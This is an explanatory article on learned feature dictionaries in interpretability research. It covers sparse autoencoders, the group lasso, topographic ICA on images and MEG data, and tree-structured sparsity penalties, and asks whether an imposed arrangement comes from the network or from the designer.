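# Imposing topographic or group structure on learned feature dictionaries

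## Feature dictionaries and ways to structure them

A feature dictionary is a list of directions that researchers use to describe a neural network's internal activity. It is a tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Each direction stands for a candidate feature, a property of the input that the network may represent, such as Arabic script in a text or a curved edge in a picture. An algorithm learns the directions from recordings of the network's activity, and people then try to work out what each one responds to. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back to a 1996 algorithm by Olshausen and Field. Given only natural images and a requirement that few detectors be active at once, the algorithm learned small oriented edge detectors like those in the visual cortex.

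Most dictionaries are plain lists, in which neighboring entries have no particular connection. Some researchers instead fix an arrangement before training, so that related features end up together, or so that a concept that one direction can't capture gets several. An arrangement built in at the start will usually still be there at the end, whatever the network is like, so researchers have to ask of every structured dictionary whether its structure came from the network or from the designer.

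### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point, or vector, in a space of 512 dimensions. It is hard to know what the numbers mean, even though none of them are hidden. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that experimenters can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

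Reading a network one neuron at a time sometimes works, but it often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

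There are several ways a neuron can come to respond to more than one feature. The simplest is a rotation, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with two neurons and two features. When each feature lies along a different neuron's axis, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

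A second cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a small example with one neuron and two features, where one feature adds 1 to the neuron's value and the other subtracts 1. A positive value means the first feature is present, and a negative value means the second is. This fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur in one out of ten thousand, so two rare features can share a neuron with few errors.

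Even without superposition, training can favour polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token, and a neuron that can only be on or off. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Forcing networks to be sparse therefore does not by itself make their neurons interpretable.

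### Rebuilding an activation from a few atoms

If neurons are the wrong units, one can look for better ones after training. Dictionary learning supposes that each activation vector x is roughly a sum of a few directions taken from a long list:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ are the atoms, b is a fixed offset, and the coefficients z₁ to zₘ, most of them zero, make up the code. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations recorded from a layer of 512 neurons, and focused on a dictionary with 4,096 atoms. When atoms outnumber neurons, many different codes can reconstruct the same activation, and the preference for sparse codes determines which one is used.

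A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns the atoms and a rule for computing the code at the same time. An encoder turns the activation into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into an estimate x̂ of the activation:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W and c are learned weights and offsets, and the columns of D are the atoms. In the older recipe, training minimises

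‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients times a constant λ that the designer chooses; a larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, hold every atom to length one, since training could otherwise dodge the penalty by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller.

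Designers want to limit the number of active atoms, but optimizing that count directly is a hard combinatorial problem, so they penalize the L1 norm of the coefficients instead. A coefficient of 5 and a coefficient of 4 both count as one active atom, but the 5 gets a larger L1 penalty, so training biases all coefficients toward zero.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this with the TopK rule. The encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. With k = 2, the entries (0.2, 3, 1.1, 4) become (0, 3, 0, 4). The designer sets the number of active atoms directly, and the entries that remain keep their full size. At equal sparsity, TopK dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately than L1 dictionaries, and the margin grew with scale. Gao and colleagues trained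 the largest, with 16 million atoms, on activations from GPT-4.

Accurate reconstruction is a poor goal on its own because a dictionary can achieve it without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary that uses one atom at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an atom for every possible activation.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the atoms make better units than neurons. They had a language model write a description of each feature and then use the description to predict where the feature would be active in new text. SAE features scored higher than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one.

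### Flat dictionaries and four arrangements

Both recipes produce a flat dictionary, meaning that the training objective sets no predefined relationships between atoms. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, "The order of the dictionary columns is arbitrary." Reordering the atoms and their code entries in the same way leaves the reconstruction and loss unchanged. The L1 penalty sums activation magnitudes and TopK selects the largest activations, so neither depends on the order of the atoms.

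Researchers can only look for relations among a flat dictionary's atoms after training. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, used a standard layout algorithm to map their features onto a plane. This post hoc grouping had no influence on which atoms training produced. Flat dictionaries still rest on assumptions. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the prior implied by the L1 penalty, under which coefficients are independent across atoms and across tokens.

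Imposed structure breaks the symmetry among atoms, and the cases fall into four kinds:

- With groups, the designer sorts the atoms into small blocks, and training favours codes that switch a whole block on or off.
- On a grid, every atom has a fixed place on a sheet, and training favours codes in which neighbouring atoms are active together.
- In a tree, an atom may be active only if the atoms above it are active too.
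- With smoothness over time, training favours codes, or parts of codes, that change little from one moment or token to the next.

Statisticians and signal-processing researchers worked on most of these arrangements long before anyone applied them to language models. Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, describe penalties for groups, sequences, grids and trees, with uses ranging from denoising images to finding the parts of a genome that matter for diagnosing tumours. In that setting there was often an independent reason for the arrangement, such as the order of positions along a chromosome. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, say explicitly that their method takes the tree as "known beforehand". Nobody has comparable knowledge of how the features inside a neural network are arranged,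 so an interpretability researcher who borrows the method has to guess the arrangement.

### The group lasso

Several structured dictionaries rest on the same penalty, the group lasso. The designer divides the positions of the code into blocks that don't overlap. The length of a block is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients, and the penalty is the sum of the lengths:

Ω(z) = ‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + … + ‖z_G‖

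where z₁ to z_G now stand for whole blocks instead of single coefficients. Some versions multiply each length by a weight.

A code with four positions can be split into the groups {1,2} and {3,4}. The codes (3,4,0,0) and (3,0,4,0) both have an L1 norm of 3 + 4 = 7, but the group lasso, which adds up the Euclidean lengths of the groups, gives the first a lower penalty. In (3,4,0,0), both nonzero coefficients are in the first group, so the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. In (3,0,4,0), the groups have lengths 3 and 4, so the penalty is 7.

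The group lasso penalty rises less when a new coefficient is added to a block that is already active. If the first block already holds a 3, adding a 4 to that block raises the penalty from 3 to 5, while adding the 4 to an empty block raises it from 3 to 7. Bach and colleagues describe the group lasso as an L1 penalty on the list of the blocks' L2 norms. It pushes whole blocks to zero but does not make the code sparse inside a block that remains. If every block contains a single atom, the group lasso reduces to the L1 penalty.

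The group lasso penalty also does not depend on how activity is divided within a block. The blocks (5,0) and (3,4) both have length 5, so they receive the same penalty, whereas their L1 penalties are 5 and 7. L1 thus favours activations that line up with individual atoms. Under the group lasso, rotating the activations within a block leaves the penalty unchanged, so the unit is the plane that the two atoms span, and the atoms are just one choice of axes for it. This suits a concept whose activations run around a circle, since every point on the circle has the same penalty.

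In computation, the penalty takes the form of a shrinkage step. Given a block u, one looks for the block v that minimises

½‖v − u‖² + θ‖v‖

which balances closeness to u against the length of v, with θ setting the strength of the penalty. Among all blocks of a given length, the one closest to u points the same way as u, so only the length remains to be found. If u has length ℓ and v has length t, the quantity to minimise is ½(ℓ − t)² + θt. It is smallest at t = ℓ − θ, or at t = 0 if ℓ is less than θ. The answer is therefore

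v = max(1 − θ/ℓ, 0) · u

With θ = 2, the block (3, 4) has length 5, so it is multiplied by 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 and becomes (1.8, 2.4). Its length drops to 3 and the ratio between its coefficients stays the same. The corresponding step for L1 subtracts 2 from each coefficient separately and gives (1, 2), which changes the ratio. A weak block such as (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1, becomes zero.

At a stronger setting, θ = 3.5, the designer's grouping can determine which atoms stay active. The codes (3, 4, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 4, 0) have the same nonzero coefficients, but only the first has both in the same block. The step shrinks the first code to (0.9, 1.2, 0, 0), so both atoms stay active. It shrinks the second to (0, 0, 0.5, 0), because the block containing the 3 falls below the threshold.

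Fel and colleagues use this step in one of their block-sparse featurizers, which are autoencoders whose units are blocks of atoms. Their other two designs replace it with a block version of TopK, which keeps the k longest blocks without shrinking their coefficients. Both still select whole blocks, and the designer still decides how many atoms go into each.

### Imposed and discovered structure

The arithmetic above is the main reason for caution. A penalty that rewards a pattern tends to produce that pattern. If a dictionary trained with the group lasso gives codes in which atoms switch on block by block, this is weak evidence that the network uses blocks, because the penalty would probably have produced such codes even if the network did not use blocks.

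The contents of the blocks are more interesting, because training decides which features fill the slots the designer has fixed. But the contents can also mislead. Suppose that a network has one feature for legal vocabulary and another for long sentences, and handles the two separately. Legal documents tend to have both, so the two features are often active together, and the group lasso gives a lower penalty when they share a block (5 instead of 7 in the example above). The grouping would then reflect a correlation in the texts, not how the network computes. Bricken and colleagues raise the same worry about single atoms, since an autoencoder trained only on activations could in theory learn only the structure of the training data.

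Flat dictionaries are not neutral. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that even the basic objective, reconstruction plus L1, heavily shapes the best solution. Fel and colleagues treat any sparse dictionary method as a hypothesis about how the activations arise, which would make a flat list a hypothesis too. A flat dictionary may show no groups because its objective doesn't include them.

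Failures to impose a structure can be more informative than successes. If the objective favors an arrangement and the result is still poor, or comes only with a large loss of accuracy, the penalty cannot explain that result. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, stress that dividing a dictionary into groups does not ensure that the information about a concept ends up in one group, and cite experiments on artificial data in which single factors split across blocks.

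How much evidence one needs also depends on the claim. Shi and colleagues separate six claims about a feature, which become more demanding as they go:

1. The activations carry some information about the feature.
2. A specified kind of decoder can read its value accurately.
3. The method has found the feature's actual direction.
4. The network behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.
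5. Changing the feature changes behaviour in the way claimed.
6. The account predicts results to which nobody fitted it.

A grouped dictionary might easily satisfy the fourth claim without showing whether the network treats a group as a unit. It might also be useful just as a compact description, with no claim about how the network works. Its usefulness wouldn't establish the stronger claims, which need further tests.

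### Evidence that counts for more

One test of a dictionary learning method is whether it recovers known features from artificial activations, which the experimenter generates from chosen atoms, codes and an arrangement. The experimenter can then score directions and coefficients separately, which matters because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well with the wrong atoms. Success on data built this way may not carry over to a real network. For structured dictionaries, it seems just as important to run the method on artificial data *without* the arrangement, because if it finds trees in data that has none, the trees come from the method.

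Networks trained on board games are a compromise, because the rules of the game determine the true state of the board. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues with a model trained on transcripts of chess games. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single atoms track properties of the board, and 0.85 on rebuilding the board from the most reliable atoms. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the right answers, scored 0.98 on both. The dictionaries therefore missed a good part of the information about the board that was in the activations.

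A second kind of evidence, which is available for ordinary language models, is agreement with facts not used in training. Gao and colleagues collected 61 labelled datasets on properties they expected a good dictionary to capture, such as sentiment and the language of a text, and measured how well the best single atom predicted each label. The scores improved as the autoencoder trained, although it never saw a label. For an arrangement of atoms, the equivalent would be a block that places the months in calendar order even though the training objective did not include the calendar. One weakness of this evidence is that the list of properties depends on what people find natural, as Gao and colleagues concede about their own list. Another is that a search through millions of atoms for the best match will find some good matches by luck.

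Null models test whether a result could have arisen by chance. The experimenter runs the same procedure on a randomized version of the data, the network or the dictionary, where there should be nothing to find, and compares the results. In the chess experiment, dictionaries trained on an untrained network scored 0.11 and 0.01, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for those trained on the trained network, so most of the latter scores came from what the network had learned. However, a probe on the untrained network scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the transcript. Without the control, that score could be mistaken for knowledge of chess. Random baselines have also come close to trained dictionaries on several standard measures of SAE quality. To test an arrangement, one can assign the same atoms to blocks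 at random, scramble the positions on a grid or shuffle the order of the tokens, and then measure how much of the reported structure remains.

All of these can show that structure is present in the activations, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention. Bricken and colleagues found an atom for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the atom was active. When they subtracted the atom's contribution and ran the rest of the network, its predictions of Arabic text got worse. This is good evidence because the SAE is trained without using the network's output. Cunningham and colleagues ran a model on sentences about who gave what to whom, and swapped in coefficients from a version of the sentence with a different name. They needed fewer swaps to change the model's predictions to those for the new sentence than they did with principal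 components, a standard decomposition into directions of greatest variance.

Those interventions test individual atoms, but testing how atoms are arranged is harder. If changing a whole block has the same effect as changing its atoms one by one and adding up the results, grouping them explains nothing more than a flat list would. Shi and colleagues discuss a case that comes close to the evidence needed. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days and months on circles in two-dimensional planes, and that replacing the contents of those planes changed the models' answers on two tasks. This shows that the models use what the planes contain. Researchers still dispute whether the circle itself is the unit, because correlated one-dimensional features can also form a circle when a network compresses them into a single layer.

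## A grid of features learned from natural images

In *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) trained a dictionary on small patches of photographs and arranged its atoms on a grid as part of the training. They had no neural network to interpret, so the question about imposed structure here is simply whether the arrangement came from the photographs or from the researchers. They wrote their assumptions as formulas, which lets us follow how a grid gets into a dictionary.

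### Components that ICA leaves dependent

Their method modifies ordinary independent component analysis, or ICA, which models the data as

x = As

Here x is a patch written as a list of pixel values, the columns of A are the atoms, and s is the code, whose entries statisticians call components. Usually there are as many atoms as dimensions, so A has an inverse W, and each component sᵢ = wᵢᵀx is the response of one filter, where wᵢ is a row of W. Any invertible A reproduces the data perfectly, so ICA picks the one whose components are as statistically independent as possible, meaning that the value of one gives little information about the others. When applied to photographs, ICA learns edge detectors much like those of Olshausen and Field.

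The components ICA learns have no meaningful order, as in any flat dictionary. But Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that these "independent" components are often clearly dependent on each other. ICA chooses only among linear decompositions, and none of these removes all the dependence in photographs. They propose using the remaining dependence as information about which components belong together.

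One could also run ordinary ICA first and group the components post hoc by measuring their dependence. Their practical objection to this was that photographs seem to have more potential components than ICA can estimate at one time, perhaps infinitely many. Each run returns an arbitrary selection that depends on the starting point, and a component's natural neighbours may be missing from it. Using the dependence during training steers the selection toward components that fit into an order. This is an advantage, but it also means that the designer's choice of order affects the atoms themselves as well as their positions.

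### Correlation of energies

The dependence can't be ordinary correlation, because many ICA methods, including this one, force the components to be uncorrelated. Hyvärinen and colleagues use correlation of energies instead, where the energy of a component is its square. Two components with correlated energies tend to be far from zero at the same moments, although neither predicts the other's sign. A simple way to produce this is to multiply two independent variables by a shared third one:

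sᵢ = zᵢσ

sⱼ = zⱼσ

Suppose that zᵢ and zⱼ have mean zero and variance one, and that σ² is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal chance. The average of sᵢsⱼ is the product of the averages of zᵢ, zⱼ and σ², which is 0 · 0 · 1 = 0, so the components are uncorrelated. The energies sᵢ² and sⱼ² each have an average of 1, and their product has the same average as σ⁴, which is (0.04 + 3.24)/2 = 1.64. Their covariance is 1.64 − 1 = 0.64, which is also the variance of σ². If sᵢ is far from zero, we can guess that σ² is 1.8 and that sⱼ is probably far from zero too, but we can't tell the sign of sⱼ.

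The shared variance also makes the components sparse. If the z's are Gaussian, the kurtosis of each component (a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian) is three times the variance of σ², or 1.92 in the example. Each component is therefore near zero more often than a Gaussian variable of the same variance, with occasional large values.

Hyvärinen and colleagues cite evidence that photographs behave this way, from before anyone imposed a grid. Simoncelli and Schwartz had found that energy correlation was the main dependence among the outputs of edge-like filters. This suggests that the dependence is in the photographs, but it doesn't establish that the dependence has the shape of a grid.

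### The neighbourhood function

To go from pairs to a grid, the designer gives every component a fixed position and writes down a neighbourhood function h(i, j), which says how close positions i and j are. The simplest case is a line on which h(i, j) = 1 if i and j are at most m steps apart and 0 otherwise. Hyvärinen and colleagues treat h as "known and fixed", and leave estimating it from data to future work. The model then generates a patch in four steps:

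1. Draw a non-negative number uₖ for every position k.
2. Give each component the scale σᵢ = φ(Σₖ h(i, k)uₖ), where φ is a fixed function that turns the local sum into a scale.
3. Draw each component as sᵢ = σᵢzᵢ, with the z's independent.
4. Mix the components into a patch, x = As.

Components share variance to the extent that their neighbourhoods overlap. With m = 1, each neighbourhood holds three positions, so adjacent components share two of the u's, components two steps apart share one, and components further apart share none and are independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues could not prove in general that the energies of nearby components are positively correlated, since that depends on φ and on the distribution of the u's, but they give an argument for expecting it.

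Fitting this model exactly would require an integral over all the unobserved u's, which nobody can compute in closed form. They therefore chose a convenient φ, the inverse square root, and replaced one factor in the integral with a simpler lower bound. The approximate log-likelihood of the filters, given T patches, is

log L(W) ≈ Σₜ Σⱼ G( Σᵢ h(i, j)(wᵢᵀx(t))² ) + T log |det W|

The inner sum is the local energy around position j, which is the sum of the squared responses of all the filters in its neighbourhood. G is a fixed function of one number, and they got their best results with minus the square root, adding a small constant inside the root for numerical stability. They also rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction and kept the filters orthogonal, with length one. The last term then drops out, and training can't lower the local energies by shrinking the filters. Each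 patch has the same total energy under every allowed W, so training can only change how that energy is distributed among the components.

With the square root, the local energies become lengths, and maximising the likelihood means minimising a group lasso whose groups overlap. For example, a code on a ring of eight positions with m = 1 might contain a 3, a 4 and six zeros. If the 3 and the 4 are adjacent, the neighbourhoods that contain one or both have lengths 3, 5, 5 and 4, which add up to 17. If they are two steps apart, the lengths are 3, 3, 5, 4 and 4, which add up to 19. If they are three or more steps apart, the total is 21. Overlapping groups therefore create a gradual preference for nearness, whereas a group lasso with separate blocks distinguishes only between the same block and different blocks.

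Ordinary ICA is the special case in which each component's only neighbour is itself, so h(i, j) = 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The local energy at j is then sⱼ², and the likelihood becomes a sum of separate terms, one for each component. Because only the off-diagonal entries of h make position matter, the total in the example would be 3 + 4 = 7 wherever the two active components are.

*Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) shows that the approximate objective corresponds exactly to an energy-based model, which assigns a score to every possible patch, and not to the four-step model that Hyvärinen and colleagues first proposed. A dictionary that does well on this objective is therefore not direct evidence that images arise from shared variances as the four steps describe.

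Hyvärinen and colleagues checked that the approximation works on data generated by the four-step model. They placed 20 components on a ring, gave the algorithm the correct h, and recovered both the components and their order from several random starting points. When they gave it too small a neighbourhood, it ordered the components only in local patches. A neighbourhood somewhat larger than the true one improved the result, which surprised them.

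### The map of photographs

The main experiment used 50,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels from photographs of animals, meadows and forests. Hyvärinen and colleagues subtracted each patch's mean brightness and kept the 160 directions of greatest variance. They placed the components on a torus, a sheet whose opposite edges join, so that no component sat at a border.

The atoms looked like those of ordinary ICA, short oriented stripes at particular places in the patch, but neighbouring atoms resembled each other in ways that depended on h. With neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 positions, spatial frequency (how finely the stripes are spaced) was an important factor in the layout. With neighbourhoods of 5 × 5, orientation and location outweighed it, and the atoms became more elongated. A third version linked each component only to the four directly beside it, and the resulting order was so weak that the paper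 does not describe it in detail.

For the 3 × 3 map, Hyvärinen and colleagues also measured how the covariance of energies changes with distance on the grid. It fell at first, as the objective would encourage, but then levelled off above zero, whereas in the model it falls to zero. They concluded that image data does not follow the model exactly, though they expected the remaining covariance to disappear with much larger patches. Because the grid did not impose it, the plateau suggests that photographs have some dependence among all the components, which no arrangement into local neighbourhoods would capture.

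Arranging the components on a grid changed Hyvärinen and colleagues' measure of redundancy by about 2% relative to ordinary ICA, compared with a 50% difference between ICA and principal components. The grid is therefore at least compatible with the data. But if photographs allow many nearly equivalent sets of components, as the researchers suspect, then many other arrangements could have just as little effect on redundancy.

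### Local energies and complex cells

Neighbouring atoms were similar in orientation, frequency and location, but not in phase, which is the position of the light and dark stripes within the pattern. Sensitivity to phase also distinguishes two classes of cell in the primary visual cortex. A simple cell responds to an edge or a set of stripes with a particular orientation, location and phase. A complex cell also prefers a particular orientation, but responds about equally to every phase and tolerates small shifts in location.

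Single filters in the dictionary behave like simple cells, while the local energies behave more like complex cells because summing squared responses can reduce the effect of phase. For example, if two filters are identical except that their stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, they respond to a matching stimulus of phase θ with cos θ and sin θ. Each response changes with θ, but the sum of their squares is constant because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1.

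Hyvärinen and colleagues tested this on a larger dictionary because the smaller ones had given unsatisfactory results. They used patches of 32 × 32 pixels, a grid of 25 × 25 components and 5 × 5 neighbourhoods. They found the best stimulus for each filter and each neighbourhood, then varied one property at a time. As the phase changed, a neighbourhood's lowest response was usually at least half its highest, which was not true of single filters. Neighbourhoods also tolerated larger shifts in location than single filters did, but were about as selective for orientation.

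Independent subspace analysis is a simpler model that gives much the same result without a grid. The designer divides the components into separate groups, and components may depend on each other only within a group. This amounts to setting h(i, j) = 1 when i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The probability of a group's components depends only on the length of the vector they form. Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, suggest a log-probability proportional to minus that length. This gives the ordinary group lasso penalty, which Fel and colleagues later used for neural networks.

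Hyvärinen and Hoyer trained such a model on photographs, with 40 groups of four atoms. The atoms in each group had approximately the same orientation and frequency and lay close together, but differed considerably in phase, so each group worked like a complex cell. An earlier method by Kohonen had found shift-invariant groups only when consecutive patches came from nearby places in an image, as in a slowly changing scene. Hyvärinen and Hoyer drew their patches at random, so still pictures evidently contain enough information to learn such groups.

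In topographic ICA the groups overlap, since every component is the centre of its own neighbourhood. Hoyer and Hyvärinen say in *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics* that the map and the complex-cell properties appear together because each neighbourhood acts as one group. The overlap also makes the change from one group to the next gradual, which it isn't with separate groups.

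### Brain signals on a ring

Hyvärinen and colleagues also applied topographic ICA to magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields around a person's head. They used two minutes of data from 122 channels, recorded while the subject blinked, moved their eyes from side to side and clenched their teeth. These movements contaminate the recording, and the aim was to separate their signals from the rest. They reduced the data to 20 dimensions and placed 20 components on a ring.

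The components were very similar to those of ordinary ICA, but related ones were now next to each other. Seven signals from the biting muscles were adjacent, roughly sorted by the side of the head they came from. The signals for blinks and for sideways eye movements were also adjacent.

The subject's heartbeat and a digital watch lying one metre from the machine were also neighbours. The two are unrelated, but every position on a ring has two neighbours, so the method has to put something there. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore repeated the estimation from different starting points. The muscle cluster appeared practically every time and the eye cluster quite often, but the heartbeat and the watch were not consistently neighbours. Repetition is a simple way to separate accidents of one run from stable results, though it can't detect an error that the neighbourhood function h produces in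 every run.

### Pooled features for recognising objects

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Invariant Features Through Topographic Filter Maps*, used a grid for an engineering purpose. Computer-vision systems of the time often described image patches with SIFT, a hand-designed list of numbers meant to stay stable when an object moves or turns slightly. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wanted to learn such a description from unlabelled images. Their dictionary D has more atoms than the input has dimensions, and the code z for a patch x minimises

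½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ √( Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ² )

where the inner sum runs over the atoms in pool i, a square window on the grid, and the fixed weights wⱼ decrease away from its centre. With one atom per pool, the dictionary would be flat. They also trained a small network to predict the code directly from the patch, since the minimisation was too slow to run on every patch of an image. With that encoder and the linear decoder D, the system comes close to a sparse autoencoder with a grid penalty. Later researchers solved grid penalties like this one with convex optimization.

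One of Kavukcuoglu and colleagues' maps has 400 atoms on a 20 × 20 grid that wraps around at the edges. The pools are 6 × 6 windows spaced two positions apart, so every atom belongs to nine pools. The researchers "pre-wire" these pools before learning and let the atoms adapt, which produced a smooth map of edge detectors. Larger pools made the atoms within a pool more alike, and more overlap made the atoms change more gradually across the map. They report that the exact settings did not significantly affect the kind of features learned.

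The descriptor of a patch is the list of pool lengths. To test its stability, they shifted patches sideways, in some cases after rotating them by 25 degrees, and measured how much the descriptor changed. The pooled descriptor generally changed less than SIFT, although SIFT changed less for small shifts. It also changed less than a version of their own system with one atom per pool. This second comparison is more informative about structured dictionaries because the two versions differ in little besides the pooling.

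The recognition results against SIFT were closer:

| Test | Pooled features | SIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 photographs, linear classifier (accuracy) | 50.9% | 51.2% |
| Caltech 101, more elaborate classifier (accuracy) | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| Tiny Images, five kinds of animal (accuracy) | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST handwritten digits (error rate) | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The SIFT figures in the first, third and fourth rows are for a variant without its built-in rotation invariance. With the invariance left in, SIFT scored only 45.2% on the first test. The 65.5% score needed descriptors on a 120 × 120 grid of locations. On a 34 × 34 grid, the learned features reached 59.6%, while Kavukcuoglu and colleagues got 65% from their own implementation of SIFT. The animal test had 200 test images, so one percentage point is two images. The advantage is clearer on the digits, but SIFT is a weak baseline there, since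 a standard classifier working on raw pixels already had an error rate of 1.4%. None of these recognition tests included the one-atom-per-pool version. The results show that a learned, pooled dictionary could match a good hand-made descriptor, but not how much of the accuracy came from the grid.

### What the designer fixed and what the data determined

In all of these dictionaries, the designer fixed the positions, the number of dimensions of the grid and the neighbourhoods. Hyvärinen and colleagues chose two dimensions for "convenience of visualization only", and say that further research would have to establish what dimensionality image data really has. An edge detector has five properties (horizontal location, vertical location, orientation, frequency and phase), and a two-dimensional grid can't keep neighbouring atoms similar in all five at once. The change from frequency to orientation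 and location between the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 maps shows that the choice of h affects which properties the grid preserves, so neither map should be taken as the only organization of features in photographs.

Training on the photographs determined the shapes of the atoms and which ones became neighbours. The variation in phase is the best example of a result that h did not specify. The penalty is lower when neighbours are active together, so atoms that shared a phase and differed in some other way could have become neighbours if photographs had made those active together instead. Neighbours also had to remain uncorrelated, which kept them from becoming copies of each other.

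Imposing the wrong grid can distort the learned features themselves, as well as their layout. Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure*, tested correlated topographic analysis, a close relative of topographic ICA that allows neighbours to have ordinary correlations as well as energy correlations. They mixed ten independent components and ran each method on 20,000 observations. Ordinary ICA recovered the components well. The topographic method estimated correlations between neighbours that did not exist, and its components were mixtures of the true ones. Across 100 such datasets, it was much less accurate than ICA. Topographic ICA might do better, since it rules out ordinary correlations, but its neighbourhood function h is just as fixed.

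Sasaki and colleagues proposed estimating the dependencies along with the components. On the independent data, their method correctly found almost no dependencies. When three of the ten components were dependent, it found that block, while both ICA and the fixed grid missed it. However, the optimization problem is harder and has poor local solutions that can contain spurious correlations, so they start the search from the ICA solution.

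### How much the resemblance to cortex proves

The grid is responsible for only some of the similarities between the learned features and those of the visual cortex. The resemblance can seem like independent confirmation because the dictionary wasn't trained on brain recordings.

Ordinary ICA also learns individual filters that match simple cells, so this match is not evidence for or against the grid. Hyvärinen and Hoyer cite a comparison by van Hateren and van der Schaaf, who found that ICA filters agreed with measurements from macaque cortex on most properties.

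The complex cells in topographic ICA are partly built in, because its local energies add up the squares of several filter responses, which is the classical model of a complex cell. The model still had to learn the right combination of filters. Köster and Hyvärinen (2009), in *A Two-Layer Model of Natural Stimuli Estimated with Score Matching*, criticise older models for fixing their connections in advance, sometimes to match what physiologists had observed, because such models can't explain why the cortex has those connections. They learned the pooling weights as well, with 120 filters feeding 120 pools. Of the 14,400 weights, more than 10,000 ended up at or near zero, and the typical pool combined a few filters with similar orientation and frequency but different phases. The complex-cell result therefore doesn't depend on a fixed neighbourhood function.

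The result does depend on other choices, such as the requirement in that experiment that pooling weights not be negative. When Köster and Hyvärinen removed this constraint and changed the nonlinear functions, they got quite different units. Some computed products of two filters, and others combined a few strong positive inputs with many weak negative ones. They found no principled way to choose between the versions, and concentrated on the non-negative one because it seemed most in line with the mammalian visual cortex. Because they chose the model for this resemblance, the resemblance is weaker evidence in its favour.

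The map has the weakest support. Hyvärinen and colleagues compared the tuning of their units with that of cells, but they did not compare the layout of their map with a measured map of cortex. Both maps are two-dimensional, but for unrelated reasons, since the cortex is a sheet and the model's map was made to fit on a page. They suggest that a brain might place dependent features side by side because cells whose outputs go to the same place need less wiring if they are close together, but they call such arguments "quite speculative". Even if the argument is right for brains, it depends on connections needing physical wiring. A standard artificial network has no such constraint, although some researchers have since added a wiring penalty to language and vision models during training.

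## Trees and grids imposed by sparsity penalties

A penalty on groups of coefficients can impose many arrangements, including a grid. In 2010 and 2011, Rodolphe Jenatton, Julien Mairal, Guillaume Obozinski and Francis Bach wrote several papers on such penalties, in which the choice of groups determines whether the dictionary is arranged as a tree or a grid. They also trained flat dictionaries of the same sizes as the tree-structured ones and compared the two kinds on new data, which makes it possible to assess what an imposed tree adds.

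### The tree penalty

In *Proximal Methods for Sparse Hierarchical Dictionary Learning*, Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010) arrange the atoms in a fixed tree before training and let a code use an atom only if it also uses all of that atom's ancestors. For example, if atom 1 is the root, atom 3 is its child, and atom 5 is a child of atom 3, then a code that uses atom 5 must also use atoms 3 and 1.

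Put the other way round, if an atom is inactive, so is everything below it. This version leads directly to a penalty, because it says which coefficients should go to zero together. Every atom gets a group that contains itself and all its descendants. In the example the groups are {4}, {5}, {6}, {2,4}, {3,5,6} and {1,2,3,4,5,6}. The penalty, which Zhao, Rocha and Yu had introduced in statistics, is a weighted sum of the groups' lengths:

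Ω(z) = Σ w_g‖z_g‖

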